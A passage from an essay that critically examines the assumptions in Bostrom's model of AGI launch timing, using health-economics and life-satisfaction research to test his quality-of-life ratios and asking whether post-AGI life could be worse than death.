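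| Risk at the start | Present death rates, 3% discounting | Low death rates, 3% discounting | Low death rates, 1.5% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

The values 1.3 and 6.3 appear so often because safety progress slows at those points, making them natural times to stop waiting. Bostrom says that the fall in death rates lengthens the best pause, "but not dramatically so". That fits his scenarios in which AGI is ten or twenty years away, because much of the risk has gone before the pause begins. The description fits less well here, where the pause roughly triples at a starting risk of 80% and quadruples at 95%, even before he lowers the discount rate.

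A reader of the forum version objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but treats life extension without AGI only as a side case. Bostrom accepts that such life extension could considerably delay the best launch date, but he doesn't estimate its probability. His main results therefore assume that medicine will do little for people now alive unless AGI arrives. The reader thought this assumption fit someone over 60 with cancer better than the population as a whole. The objection seems right to me for the main tables, since a younger person has more decades in which a medical breakthrough could come.

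Another reader raised cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a slower approach to AGI. He thinks existing preservation methods may already work, but very few people sign up for them. Anti-ageing treatments would be easier to spread but have advanced slowly. He hopes AI short of full AGI might speed them up, and sees this as another reason to pause late rather than early. He also warned that a nuclear war, a pandemic or a general breakdown of order could kill many people during a long wait. If people were safe from both ageing and such disasters, he thinks even a person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AGI.

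These are reasons to think a breakthrough is uncertain, but not reasons to leave it out of the central estimate. Even a modest improvement would change the result. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait in the simple worked case, with 3% discounting, would rise from 11.3 to 17.4 years at a quality ratio of 1 and from 6.7 to 9.5 years at a ratio of 2.

If medicine alone lowered death rates as far as AGI would, the best wait before launch in the simple case at a quality ratio of 2 would be 14.1 years with 3% discounting and 47 years without it. At a ratio of 10, it would be 8.5 years with discounting and 42 years without. The only argument for launching at all would then be that a year after AGI is worth more than a healthy year now.

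## Can a year after AGI count for more than a year in full health?

A year after AGI cannot count for more than a year in full health on the scale that health economists use, because no state of health scores above 1. AGI could improve the quality of life only by as much as people's health now falls short of perfect. That shortfall is small in England. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) applied the newest British formula to questionnaires from 7,169 adults in *EQ-5D population norms for England* and found an average weight of 0.891. If AGI gave everyone perfect health, the quality ratio would be 1/0.891, or about 1.12. An older version of the questionnaire and formula gave an average of 0.867, for a ratio of 1.15. Surveys elsewhere found similar averages, with 0.919 in *Population norms for the EQ-5D-3L and EQ-5D-5L in Peninsular Malaysia* and 0.85 in a German survey, *Health-Related quality of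 life*, for ratios of 1.09 and 1.18.

These averages probably overstate the quality of the years that people have left. The English survey leaves out people in communal establishments such as care homes. It also records people's health at their present age, but their remaining years will mostly come at older ages and bring more illness. The questionnaire also misses minor problems. The 44.6% of adults who reported no problem in any of its five areas score 1 and cannot score higher, however tired or unfit they may be. When the survey asked people to rate their health that day from 0 to 100, the average was 79. Raising that average to 100 would give a ratio of about 1.26, although zero on this scale means the worst imaginable health rather than death.

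None of this brings the ratio near 2, which would require an average weight of 0.5 today. In the German survey, people who called their health "fair" averaged 0.67 and those who called it "poor" averaged 0.35, so a ratio of 2 would apply to someone whose health is between the two. A ratio of 10 would require a weight of 0.1, less than half the average of 0.243 among English adults who rate their health as very bad.

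A ratio of 1.12 would also have little effect on when to launch. In the worked case with 3% discounting, it shortens the best wait from 11.3 years to 10.1, while a ratio of 2 shortens it to 6.7.

Bostrom's ratios of 2 and 10 must therefore measure something wider than health. He gives life now a weight of 1 and life after AGI a weight of 2 or 10, and calls these a "small" and a "large" quality difference without explaining how he chose them. In health economics, a weight of 1 means full health, which the average person falls short of. His unit is in effect one year of life at today's average quality, where quality covers everything that makes a person's life good for them, including pleasure, friendship and freedom. This is a sensible thing to measure, but nobody can compare results in this unit with NICE's price per QALY, and the surveys behind the health weights do not support any particular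 ratio.

### What "twice as good" would mean

The time trade-off gives the claim a definite meaning. Suppose a person must choose between two more years of life as it is now and one year of life after AGI, with death at the end of either. If life after AGI is twice as good, the two options are equally good. If it is ten times as good, a 40-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 would be equally well off dying at 44, provided that the last four years came after AGI.

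Even people in poor health are often reluctant to give up time for a better life. Bostrom cites a 1998 study in which Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. Those patients' answers imply a weight of at least 11/12 for their present state, and so a quality ratio of at most 1.09 for excellent health. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less time.

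Bostrom uses the study to show that very old people value staying alive more than others assume. People who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time for better health. But the study is also evidence against a high quality ratio. If most of these patients would not give up two months in twelve for excellent health, it is a large step to assume that much healthier people would give up six in twelve for life after AGI.

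The comparison is limited because one year of excellent health at 80 is far less than what Bostrom has in mind. People near death may also value each month for reasons that have little to do with how pleasant it is, such as wanting to meet a grandchild, so they could refuse to trade time for better health even if it would improve their quality of life.

### Can people judge a life they have never lived?

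Nobody has lived after AGI, so any answer has to come from people imagining it. Health economists face a milder version of this problem because they can ask patients who have an illness instead of asking the public to imagine it.

Bodies that assess treatments in the United States, Britain and Canada require the public's valuations of health states wherever possible, according to *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis*. *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* explains that the usual reason is democratic legitimacy. The main argument for asking patients instead is that they know what the condition is like.

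People with a health condition and the general public often rate the same health problems differently. In *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, 5,037 people with chronic back pain rated their own health 0.069 higher on average than the value calculated from the public's answers. *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D* reports two sets of weights for one mobility questionnaire. The public's weights were 0.039 lower on average than those from people with impaired mobility, and the gap was wider for severe problems.

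Whether patients and the public value health states differently seems to depend partly on whether patients are rating their own health. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* discusses a meta-analysis in which the two groups gave almost identical values to hypothetical states, but patients gave higher values when they rated their own. The direction of the difference also varies between diseases. In *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, the public gave lower values than survivors did, but the discussion cites another study in which the public gave higher values than people with breast or colorectal cancer.

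*Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviews arguments about whether patients or healthy people judge an illness more accurately. One is that healthy people focus on the change from their present state and forget that they would adapt to the illness. Someone imagining life after AGI could similarly focus on the relief when disease and dull work end, and overlook how ordinary that life could feel twenty years later. Their ratio would then be too high. It could also be too low, if the best parts of that life are things nobody has experienced yet.

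Researchers can check how wrong people are about illness. *Are preferences over health states informed?* describes a test that compares what the public expects illness to do to people's activities, enjoyment, independence and relationships with what patients report. The same test for AGI would need people who had already lived with it. The gaps of 0.04 and 0.07 in the studies above are small compared with the difference between ratios of 2 and 10, but they concern conditions that many respondents will have seen in friends or relatives, so we can't use them to estimate how badly people might misjudge a life that nobody has seen.

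People who survived a successful launch could compare life before and after it, since they would remember both. But their comparisons might be unreliable, because people's standards change with their circumstances. A survivor might look back on life in 2026 as grim even if it had seemed good at the time. Their answers would also come too late to help anyone decide whether to launch.

Asking people now would still be worthwhile, because they would bear the risk. A survey could describe life after AGI and ask what chance of death they would accept to get it. Their answers would measure how attractive they found the description, which matters for whether they consent to a launch. But Bostrom's calculation is about whether the launch would be good for them, which depends on how good the life would turn out to be.

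### Measuring life satisfaction instead

Health is only one part of how well a life goes, so wellbeing researchers ask people to rate their lives as a whole. In the best-known survey question, respondents place themselves on a ladder where 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 is the worst. A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point on such a scale for one person for one year. The UK Treasury includes the unit in its guidance on evaluating policies. A policy that raised 100 people from 5 to 6 for two years would produce 200 WELLBYs.

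That calculation needs only the difference between two scores. Valuing extra years of life also requires a neutral point, the score at which being alive is neither good nor bad for the person. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) gives the example of someone whose life is saved and who lives another 30 years at a score of 7. If the neutral point is 5, those years are worth 2 points each, or 60 WELLBYs in total. If it is 2, the same years are worth 5 points each, or 150 WELLBYs.

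The quality ratio depends on the neutral point in the same way. Let s be average life satisfaction today and n the neutral point, and suppose that everyone would score 10 after AGI. Then

q1/q0 = (10 − n)/(s − n)

This assumes that every step on the ladder is worth the same, so that going from 9 to 10 improves a life as much as going from 5 to 6.

For s, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for 147 countries between 2023 and 2025, from 1.4 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland. Their mean is about 5.6, but it weights Iceland and India equally. Bostrom's model counts people rather than countries, so a population-weighted average suits it better. The Happier Lives Institute's *6 lessons about world happiness from the World Happiness Report* gives 2024 averages of 5.5 when every country counts equally and 5.3 when every person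 does. The table shows the quality ratio for 5.6 and 5.3.

| Neutral point | Average satisfaction 5.6 | Average satisfaction 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 2.82 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 16.7 |

The choice of average hardly matters if the neutral point is 2, but if it is 5, a fall of 0.3 in average satisfaction doubles the ratio. The average life is then so close to neutral that a small drop in its score removes a large share of its value.

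### Where is the neutral point?

The 2.82 in the table is the mean of the eight estimates that Dupret and Plant collected, which range from 0.56 to 6.05. Much of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. The lowest estimate is from IDinsight, which asked 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what point on the ladder life becomes worse than dying. A British pilot survey produced an estimate of 1.26 with a question about when life is no longer worth living, and 5.30 with one about where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance. The highest estimate came from asking 101 people for the lowest level at which an extra year would be acceptable.

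Most of the samples are small. The largest survey, by Jamison and colleagues, asked 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the United Kingdom to compare policies that save lives. Its estimates were 2.39 when the alternative was dying and 2.54 when the alternative was not existing. With an average satisfaction of 5.3, these would give a quality ratio of about 2.6 or 2.7.

Dupret and Plant doubt that surveys can settle the question, because the answer depends partly on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, the natural neutral point is the middle of a happiness scale, where a person is neither happy nor unhappy overall. If it is life satisfaction, people may be entitled to decide at what score their life is worth continuing. They suggest that someone who puts the neutral point for satisfaction at 2 may mean that a life rated 2 would contain about as much happiness as unhappiness.

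Putting the neutral point at 0 would mean that no life could be bad, since nobody can score below 0. Putting it at 5 would be even more troubling, because extending an average person's life would count as harming them in 46 of the 147 countries that Helliwell and colleagues rank. Average satisfaction is below 5 in those countries, which include India, Pakistan and Nigeria.

A neutral point of 5 makes Bostrom's ratio of 10 easy to reach. With world satisfaction at 5.3, people would need to average only 8 after AGI, slightly more than Finns do now. But the ratio would be high mainly because life today counts for so little. The average year would be worth only 0.3 points, so each person would lose little if everyone alive died. Few people who accept Bostrom's ratio because they expect a wonderful future would accept that conclusion.

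With a neutral point of 2, the same calculation gives much lower ratios. Raising the whole world to Finland's level would give a ratio of about 1.7. A ratio of 2 would require average satisfaction of 8.6, which no country has come close to. A ratio of 10 would require an average of 35, which is impossible because the scale's maximum is 10.

### Could life be better than 10 out of 10?

A ratio of 10 might still be right if the best life after AGI would be far better than anything the ladder can record. The top step is the best life that respondents can imagine for themselves, and people may be poor judges of how good life could become. A reader commenting on *Can we trust wellbeing surveys*, a report on the British pilot survey, wrote that most of their worst days after therapy were better than most of their best days before it. They said their younger self had no way of knowing how satisfied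 with life a person could be.

Extending the ladder would not solve this. After AGI, people might have a much higher standard for the best possible life and still place themselves at 6. Their lives could be several times better than today's while survey scores hardly changed. The score of 10 in the formula is therefore neither a firm upper limit on welfare nor a prediction of what people would answer.

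Bostrom has defended a much larger range of welfare elsewhere. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that the minds of humans and other animals are a small part of the range of minds that could exist. They think some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which would turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently than any human can. Such a mind might feel pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce, and it might run so fast that it had many years of experience in one calendar year.

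Only part of this argument bears on the quality ratio. A mind could be a super-beneficiary because it needed few resources to run, even if each year of its life were no better than a human year. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that the case also rests partly on how many digital minds there could be. A million contented minds might have more total welfare than one person, but that does not make a year better for any of them. A mind that ran ten times as fast as a human brain would get ten years of experience from each calendar year, and an analyst could record this as a quality ratio of 10. But the gain would be in length of life, so anyone who had already counted the extra time as extra years would be counting it twice.

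More intense pleasure is the improvement that could justify a high ratio. If wellbeing is just pleasure, and an hour could contain ten times as much enjoyment as the best hour of a present life with nothing else lost, the ratio could pass 10. No known law of nature limits enjoyment to what human brains can reach. On other views of welfare, a ratio this high is less obvious, because a friendship or an achievement does not become ten times as valuable when it brings ten times as much pleasure.

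New digital minds would add nothing to the total in Bostrom's timing paper, however happy they were, because the paper counts only people alive now. It also sets aside digital minds with moral status as one of several exotic topics. Existing people could have years that count for more than a year in full health only if AGI could change their brains, or move their minds onto computers (uploading), and leave them the same people afterwards. That may be possible, but it is a much stronger assumption than better medicine and greater wealth, and Bostrom says his argument does not depend on uploading.

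A ratio of 2 is thus an optimistic but intelligible forecast. The world's average satisfaction would rise from 5.3 to 8.6 if the neutral point is 2, or to 7.6, slightly below Finland's level today, if it is 3. Evidence about what makes people satisfied could support or undermine such a forecast. A ratio of 10 requires assuming kinds of experience that nobody has had, unless the neutral point is set so high that most lives today count as barely worth living.

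Bostrom doesn't present either ratio, 2 or 10, as an estimate. The choice between them matters most when AGI adds few years of life. If AGI improved life without lengthening it, perfect health for everyone would justify an extinction risk of about 11%, using the English average for current health. Ratios of 2 and 10 would raise that to 50% and 90%, but no survey has yet measured anything that would justify the increase.

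## What would make life after AGI better than life now?

Bostrom describes how AI could improve life after AGI by curing diseases, stopping ageing, making people rich, freeing them from work they do only for the money, and changing how they think and feel. Happiness researchers have studied milder versions of several of these changes. Their results support a quality ratio between 1 and 2 better than a higher one, unless technology alters how people think and feel as well as their circumstances.

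### What Bostrom and Amodei expect

Bostrom expects superintelligent AI to cure every disease and to return old and sick people to "full youthful vigor". Doctors could regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, or kill every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. He also expects a far richer world and better advice for governments on avoiding wars. Many people think a life is more or less complete at seventy, and he suspects this is because old age now brings pain, loneliness and a loss of independence, all of which could end.

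*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known case from inside the industry that AGI could make life better. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and suggests that they could make a century of progress in five to ten years. The gains would come in health, mental health, economic development, government, and work and meaning. He is most confident about biology, where he thinks AI could make major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, ten times as often as they are made now. These discoveries currently come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of progress in the field.

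Amodei calls his predictions guesses and admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. Both writers also say much more about what people would have than about how satisfied they would be with it, although a quality weight depends on satisfaction.

### How much would curing disease add?

Perfect health for everyone would give a quality ratio of only about 1.12 on health economists' scale. That scale records a person's own symptoms, but illness also burdens the relatives who nurse the sick and grieve for the dead. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) cites an earlier American survey with more than 450,000 responses. In that survey, being a caregiver affected people's mood about as much as a fourfold difference in income did, and a headache affected it more than three times as much. If every fourfold step in income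 has the same effect, a headache affects mood more than a 64-fold difference in income.

Headaches pass, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of illness. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), the psychologist Richard Lucas used annual surveys of the same people in Germany and Britain to follow 951 people who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and recovered little in later years. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. It is roughly two points on the ladder from 0 to 10, so life satisfaction fell by about 0.8 to 2.5 points. Other researchers have found more recovery, though only partial.

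A cure could therefore greatly improve life for the people who most need one. Suppose a severe disability has lowered someone from the world average of 5.3 to 2.8. If the neutral point is 2, their life is worth 0.8 points a year, and a full cure would make it worth 3.3, about four times as much. The average for everyone would rise far less. If one person in ten had lost the same 2.5 points, curing them all would add 0.25 points to the world average, for a quality ratio of about 1.08.

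These gains might last. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) reports the economist Richard Easterlin's view that people get used to changes in health and family life less than to changes in income.

### How much would ten times the income add?

Happiness tends to rise with the logarithm of income. Each doubling adds about the same amount, whether it takes someone from $5,000 to $10,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, found this pattern across 155 countries with over 95% of the world's population, and found no income above which more money stopped making a difference. In an American poll they also examined, 35% of people with household incomes under $10,000 called themselves very happy. Everyone with a household income over $500,000 did, though there were only eight such respondents.

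Across countries, each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income per head went with a rise of 0.33 standard deviations on the ladder. A tenfold rise in income is 2.3 of these units, so it would add 0.76 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points, and lift the world average from 5.3 to 6.8. With a neutral point of 2, the value of an average year would rise from 3.3 to 4.8, a quality ratio of about 1.5. Income would have to rise roughly 150-fold to bring the ratio to 2 on its own.

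People's feelings during the day vary less with income than their judgements of their lives do. Killingsworth and his co-authors analysed 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who recorded how they felt several times a day on their phones. Between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, the median feeling rose by only about five points on a scale of 100. A tenfold increase in income would add about four points. If the neutral point is 50, someone who scores 65 would go from 15 points above neutral to 19, a ratio of 1.27. This ratio may be too high, since *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* lists several studies that found no link between income and daily happiness.

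All these figures compare richer and poorer people at one point in time, but AGI might make everyone richer together. Easterlin argued from 1974 onwards that this does not make a population happier in the long run. Nigeria's income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. One explanation is that people judge their income against their neighbours' incomes, which rise too. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties and found that higher incomes reduced negative emotions even if other people's incomes rose as well, but increased positive emotions only if people became richer relative to others.

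Other researchers reject Easterlin's claim. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, examined 118 series of happiness surveys, each covering at least twenty years, from 48 countries and found that happiness correlated considerably with economic growth. Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox Again* compares the first and last surveys in each country, typically 18 years apart, and also finds that satisfaction rose with income. O'Connor replies that many such studies measure recoveries from recessions. In several former communist countries, for example, the surveys began only after the economy had collapsed, so they recorded only the recovery.

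O'Connor's own summary is less discouraging for AGI than it looks. He writes that, even on the largest estimate from a study of up to 123 countries, an extra percentage point of growth a year would take about a century to raise happiness by one point. Over a century, that extra growth multiplies income only 2.7 times. If equal proportional rises in income add equal amounts of happiness, a tenfold income would add 2.3 points, more than Stevenson and Wolfers's comparison of countries implies. However, the study's other estimates are smaller, and the relationship was not statistically significant among either rich or poor countries. The long-run data are therefore consistent with either a large benefit from a tenfold income or none.

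The table shows how far the estimates differ, using a world average of 5.3, a neutral point of 2 and two ladder points per standard deviation.

| Basis for the estimate | Points added by a tenfold income | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect, as Easterlin argued | 0 | 1.0 |
| Stevenson and Wolfers, countries below $15,000 a head | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Stevenson and Wolfers, all countries | 1.5 | 1.5 |
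| Largest long-run estimate in O'Connor | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Stevenson and Wolfers, countries above $15,000 a head | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The highest ratio holds only if the steeper line among rich countries continues well beyond any country's current income. About 1.5 seems a reasonable central guess if comparisons between countries are reliable, but high if Easterlin was right.

### Would people get used to it?

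People often adapt to changes, so a new house or a higher salary pleases them less after a few years. In Bostrom's model, the weight for life after AGI never changes, so it has to describe life once people have got used to it. Suppose life becomes twice as good on the day of the launch, but half of the gain fades, with a half-life of two years. At a 3% discount rate, life over a 1,400-year life expectancy is on average 1.54 times as good as before the launch, barely above the 1.5 at which it settles.

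Lotteries are a useful test of whether wealth improves people's lives because chance decides who wins. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. The result counts against the idea that people always return to their earlier level of satisfaction. However, lottery winners also become richer than their neighbours, which cannot happen to everyone at once, so the result may not hold if AGI makes everyone richer.

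By contrast, winners of another lottery, for the right to move to New Zealand, earned much more than applicants who had lost but did not report higher wellbeing. The researchers suspected that the migrants had begun to use the survey's scale differently. Someone who now lives among richer people may need a better life than before to rate it a 7.

In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) argue that this shift, which they call rescaling, could explain Easterlin's finding. People tend to remember being less satisfied than they said they were at the time. Prati and Senik attribute much of this gap to a change in the scale, with an allowance for faulty memory, and use it to correct old survey scores. The corrected scores show that American life satisfaction rose substantially between 1959 and 2008, roughly in step with income. They also show a large fall in Ukraine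 after Russia's invasion, although the uncorrected average was the same in 2023 as in 2018.

The Ukrainian result makes rescaling more plausible, because it would be strange if a full-scale war had left people's lives as good as before. But Prati and Senik concede that no study has clearly separated rescaling from real adaptation. This matters for AGI because flat scores could hide a real improvement if people rescale, but not if they adapt.

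### Could technology change how people feel?

Adaptation depends partly on the brain. Prati and Senik cite research showing that the brain's reward circuits become less sensitive after strong stimulation, partly by reducing the number of dopamine receptors. Sufficiently advanced medicine might weaken that process, so that people kept enjoying what they have. Amodei expects people to gain more control over their own biology, and his essay also covers treatments for mental illness and improvements in ordinary people's thinking.

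Better treatment of depression and similar conditions is the least speculative way life after AGI could improve, and it could help people whom wealth does not. Killingsworth and his co-authors found that among the least happy 15% or so, happiness rose with household income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. They suggest that the remaining misery comes from causes such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that they took the $100,000 threshold from an earlier study instead of estimating it from their own data. The income at which money stops helping is therefore uncertain, but higher income still seems unlikely to cure depression.

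Raising the mood of people who are already well is a bigger step, but it is the most likely route to a high ratio. A treatment would have to keep good feelings from fading without prolonging bad ones, because adaptation also helps people recover from grief and failure. People may also not want such a treatment. Häggström complains that Bostrom's analysis counts mostly pleasant experience and neglects what people prefer. Someone who wants to be happy because their marriage is going well might see little value in feeling just as happy when it is not.

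### Is life better without work?

Most people who lose their jobs become less satisfied with life. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Lucas, Clark, Georgellis and Diener followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years. When people became unemployed, their satisfaction fell sharply and then partly recovered, but on average it did not return to its earlier level even after they found another job. O'Connor reports Easterlin's conclusion that full employment and a strong safety net make countries happier.

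Unemployment today usually brings money worries and a loss of standing, so it is a poor guide to a world in which nobody needs a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb tried to isolate the effect of lost standing in *Changing Identity: Retiring from Unemployment* (2014). They found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though they had no job before or after. They think retirement helps because society doesn't expect retirees to work. If so, much of the harm of unemployment might disappear once nobody is expected to have a job.

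Free time in itself seems to improve people's mood. In the American survey with the headache comparison, a weekend had about the same effect as a fourfold difference in income. Permanent free time might be less enjoyable, since part of the pleasure of a weekend is the break from work.

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes asked what people would do with their time. O'Reilly, who discusses the essay in a book on technology, doubts that people will run out of work. Amodei's essay lists work and meaning among the areas AI could improve, but according to a 2024 review in Daily Maverick, he is unsure about this and inclined to rely on human adaptability.

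Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is about life in a "solved world", where technology can do everything that needs doing. Without paid work, people could spend their days on hobbies, sport and raising children, but Bostrom's deeper worry is that these activities could lose their point too. There would be little reason to exercise if a pill kept people just as fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their heads. Parents might wonder whether a robot would look after their children better.

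He replies that a life can be good without being useful. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also create purposes by setting goals that rule out shortcuts, as marathon runners do when they run the course instead of taking a taxi. Some tasks would still need a particular person, because a machine cannot keep a promise on someone's behalf or take their place in a friendship or a tradition.

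Chess partly supports his view, since millions of people still play even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. But those players also have jobs, families and problems that need their help, so chess does not have to be their only source of purpose. Häggström suspects that most readers of *Deep Utopia* will find its scenarios repellent, even if they accept the argument. Some of that disgust may come from unfamiliarity, which would wear off.

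Nobody has measured how much a general loss of purpose would lower welfare, but the effect would not have to be large to matter. If a tenfold rise in income added 1.5 points to the world average and a loss of purpose took away one point, the quality ratio would fall from about 1.5 to 1.15.

### Do people expect AI to make their lives better?

Many people do not expect AI to make their lives better. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 24% of American adults thought the growing use of AI was more likely to benefit them personally, 43% thought it was more likely to harm them, and the rest were unsure. Among the AI experts surveyed, 76% expected to benefit.

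These answers can't be used as a quality weight, because the question was about AI in general. People may have been thinking of job losses or accidents, but Bostrom's weight describes life after a launch that has gone well. Someone could expect AI to harm them and still agree that life would be wonderful if AI cured every disease. The experts know more about the technology but are also more likely to earn money from it. Still, the gap between the two groups is a reason not to let developers alone judge how attractive the future is.

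### When would the better life begin?

Bostrom's model raises the quality of life on the day of the launch, when the risk of death also drops. Amodei's account of how science works suggests that these gains would come more gradually, because laboratory experiments take time however clever the scientist is, clinical trials can take years, and laws and habits add further delays.

In the worked case with 3% discounting, the best wait before launching AGI is 6.7 years if life afterwards is twice as good as it is now. If death rates fall at once but quality of life takes ten years to double, the best wait rises to 7.3 years. If death rates also take ten years to fall, it rises to 8.5 years. Slower improvements reduce the benefit of launching, so it is worth spending longer on safety.

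The model also assumes that ordinary life would never improve without AGI. Yet O'Connor notes that happiness has risen over long periods in most of the countries studied, whatever the cause. If the quality of ordinary life improved by 1% a year, the best wait in the same case would be about three months longer, because ordinary life would improve little in seven years.

The assumption matters more in a choice between launching now and never launching, particularly if AGI would not lengthen life. If life expectancy is 40 years either way and life after AGI is twice as good as life now, the break-even risk is 50% without discounting. If life without AGI improved by 1% a year, those years would be worth about 67 QALYs instead of 40, counting a year at today's quality as one QALY. Life after AGI, at a constant weight of 2, would still be worth 80, so the break-even risk would drop to 17%. With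 a life expectancy of 1,400 years after AGI, the same improvement would lower the break-even risk only from 98.6% to 97.6%.

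## What if life after AGI is worse than life now, or worse than death?

In Bostrom's model, launching AGI either kills everyone or gives everyone a long life with a positive quality weight, so the worst possible result is 0 QALYs. Several readers of the paper's forum version objected that AGI could instead leave people alive in conditions worse than death. The long lives that make launching attractive in the model would then make a bad outcome much worse, and a fairly small chance of it could outweigh all the potential gains.

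### Could people survive in servitude?

One reader described a future in which many people live in servitude they cannot escape. The reader thought this was a typical result of nearly succeeding at alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. A powerful group might obtain an AI that obeyed the group perfectly and use it to rule everyone else forever.

Another reader replied that nobody would have an economic reason to keep servants once machines did every job better. Rulers who were selfish but not cruel might even help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. The first reader answered that powerful people also want to feel dominant, and a machine can't satisfy that wish. Cheap machines would remove one old motive for slavery, but also the bargaining power that workers have now, because a ruler who needs no labour has nothing to fear from a strike. How people were treated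 would then depend on the rulers' character. One participant imagined a luxurious life with compulsory gratitude to the ruler, while another pointed to how humans treat animals.

A third response was that Bostrom had left such cases out on purpose. His paper covers only "mundane" considerations, which most educated people would not find outlandish, and sets aside "arcane" ones such as aliens, theology and infinite ethics. His list does not mention servitude or torture. One reader objected that "fates worse than death are hardly arcane", since they occur every day, and that medicine able to cure ageing could also be used to inflict far worse fates. The objection is strong, because tyranny requires less new technology than the 1,400-year life expectancy the model assumes.

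Bostrom notes that a misaligned AI might spare people, and he counts this in favour of launching. He writes that the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%, because it is far from certain that everyone would die. That depends on how good the survivors' lives would be. Suppose the AI is certain to be misaligned, and people have a 50% chance of being spared and then living 1,400 years. Launching would be better than never launching if a year of that life were worth more than about 6% of a year now. If those years were worse than death, and so had a negative weight, a higher chance of being spared would make launching worse.

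### How do health economists score states worse than death?

An ordinary time trade-off cannot produce a negative weight, because nobody can live for less than zero years. Researchers solve this by giving respondents extra hypothetical healthy years to trade away. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) tested the method now used to derive the EQ-5D's weights.

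Respondents begin with an ordinary ten-year time trade-off. Those who would rather die at once than live in the health state then compare two options. The first is ten years in full health followed by ten years in that state. The second is ten years or less in full health, and the interviewer varies its length until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If that happens at five years, the respondent would give up five healthy years to avoid ten bad ones, so the weight is −5/10, or −0.5.

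When the researchers tried this on 121 people in Rotterdam, the worst of the ten states averaged −0.104. In the newest British formula, the worst state the questionnaire can describe scores −0.567, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, so a year in that state cancels out a little over half a year in full health. An older British formula put 84 of 243 possible states below 0. In other countries, the share of states below 0 ranges from 2% in Zimbabwe to 60% in Singapore (Schneider, 2021, *The QALY is ableist*). Differences that large are a reason to be cautious about any one country's negative scores.

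Many people in these states don't seem to think they would be better off dead. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, surveyed Swedes aged 65 and over and found 115 whose health scored below 0 on the older British formula. About 45% of them described themselves as happy or fairly happy. In another study, about 45,000 Swedes valued their own current health, and even the worst state scored 0.34.

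Schneider wants health services to stop using negative weights. If a treatment gave a patient ten more years at a weight of −0.1, the standard calculation would give a loss of 1 QALY, and the health service would reject the treatment even if it cost nothing extra and the patient badly wanted it. He accepts that some people may find their lives worse than death, but they can refuse treatment.

That argument does not apply to AGI, because the fear is that people could not refuse. The Swedish evidence is more relevant, since it suggests that people can find life bearable in conditions that others imagine to be unbearable. But it concerns illness and old age, and a cruel ruler could deliberately stop people from getting used to their situation.

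### Why do the scores stop at −1?

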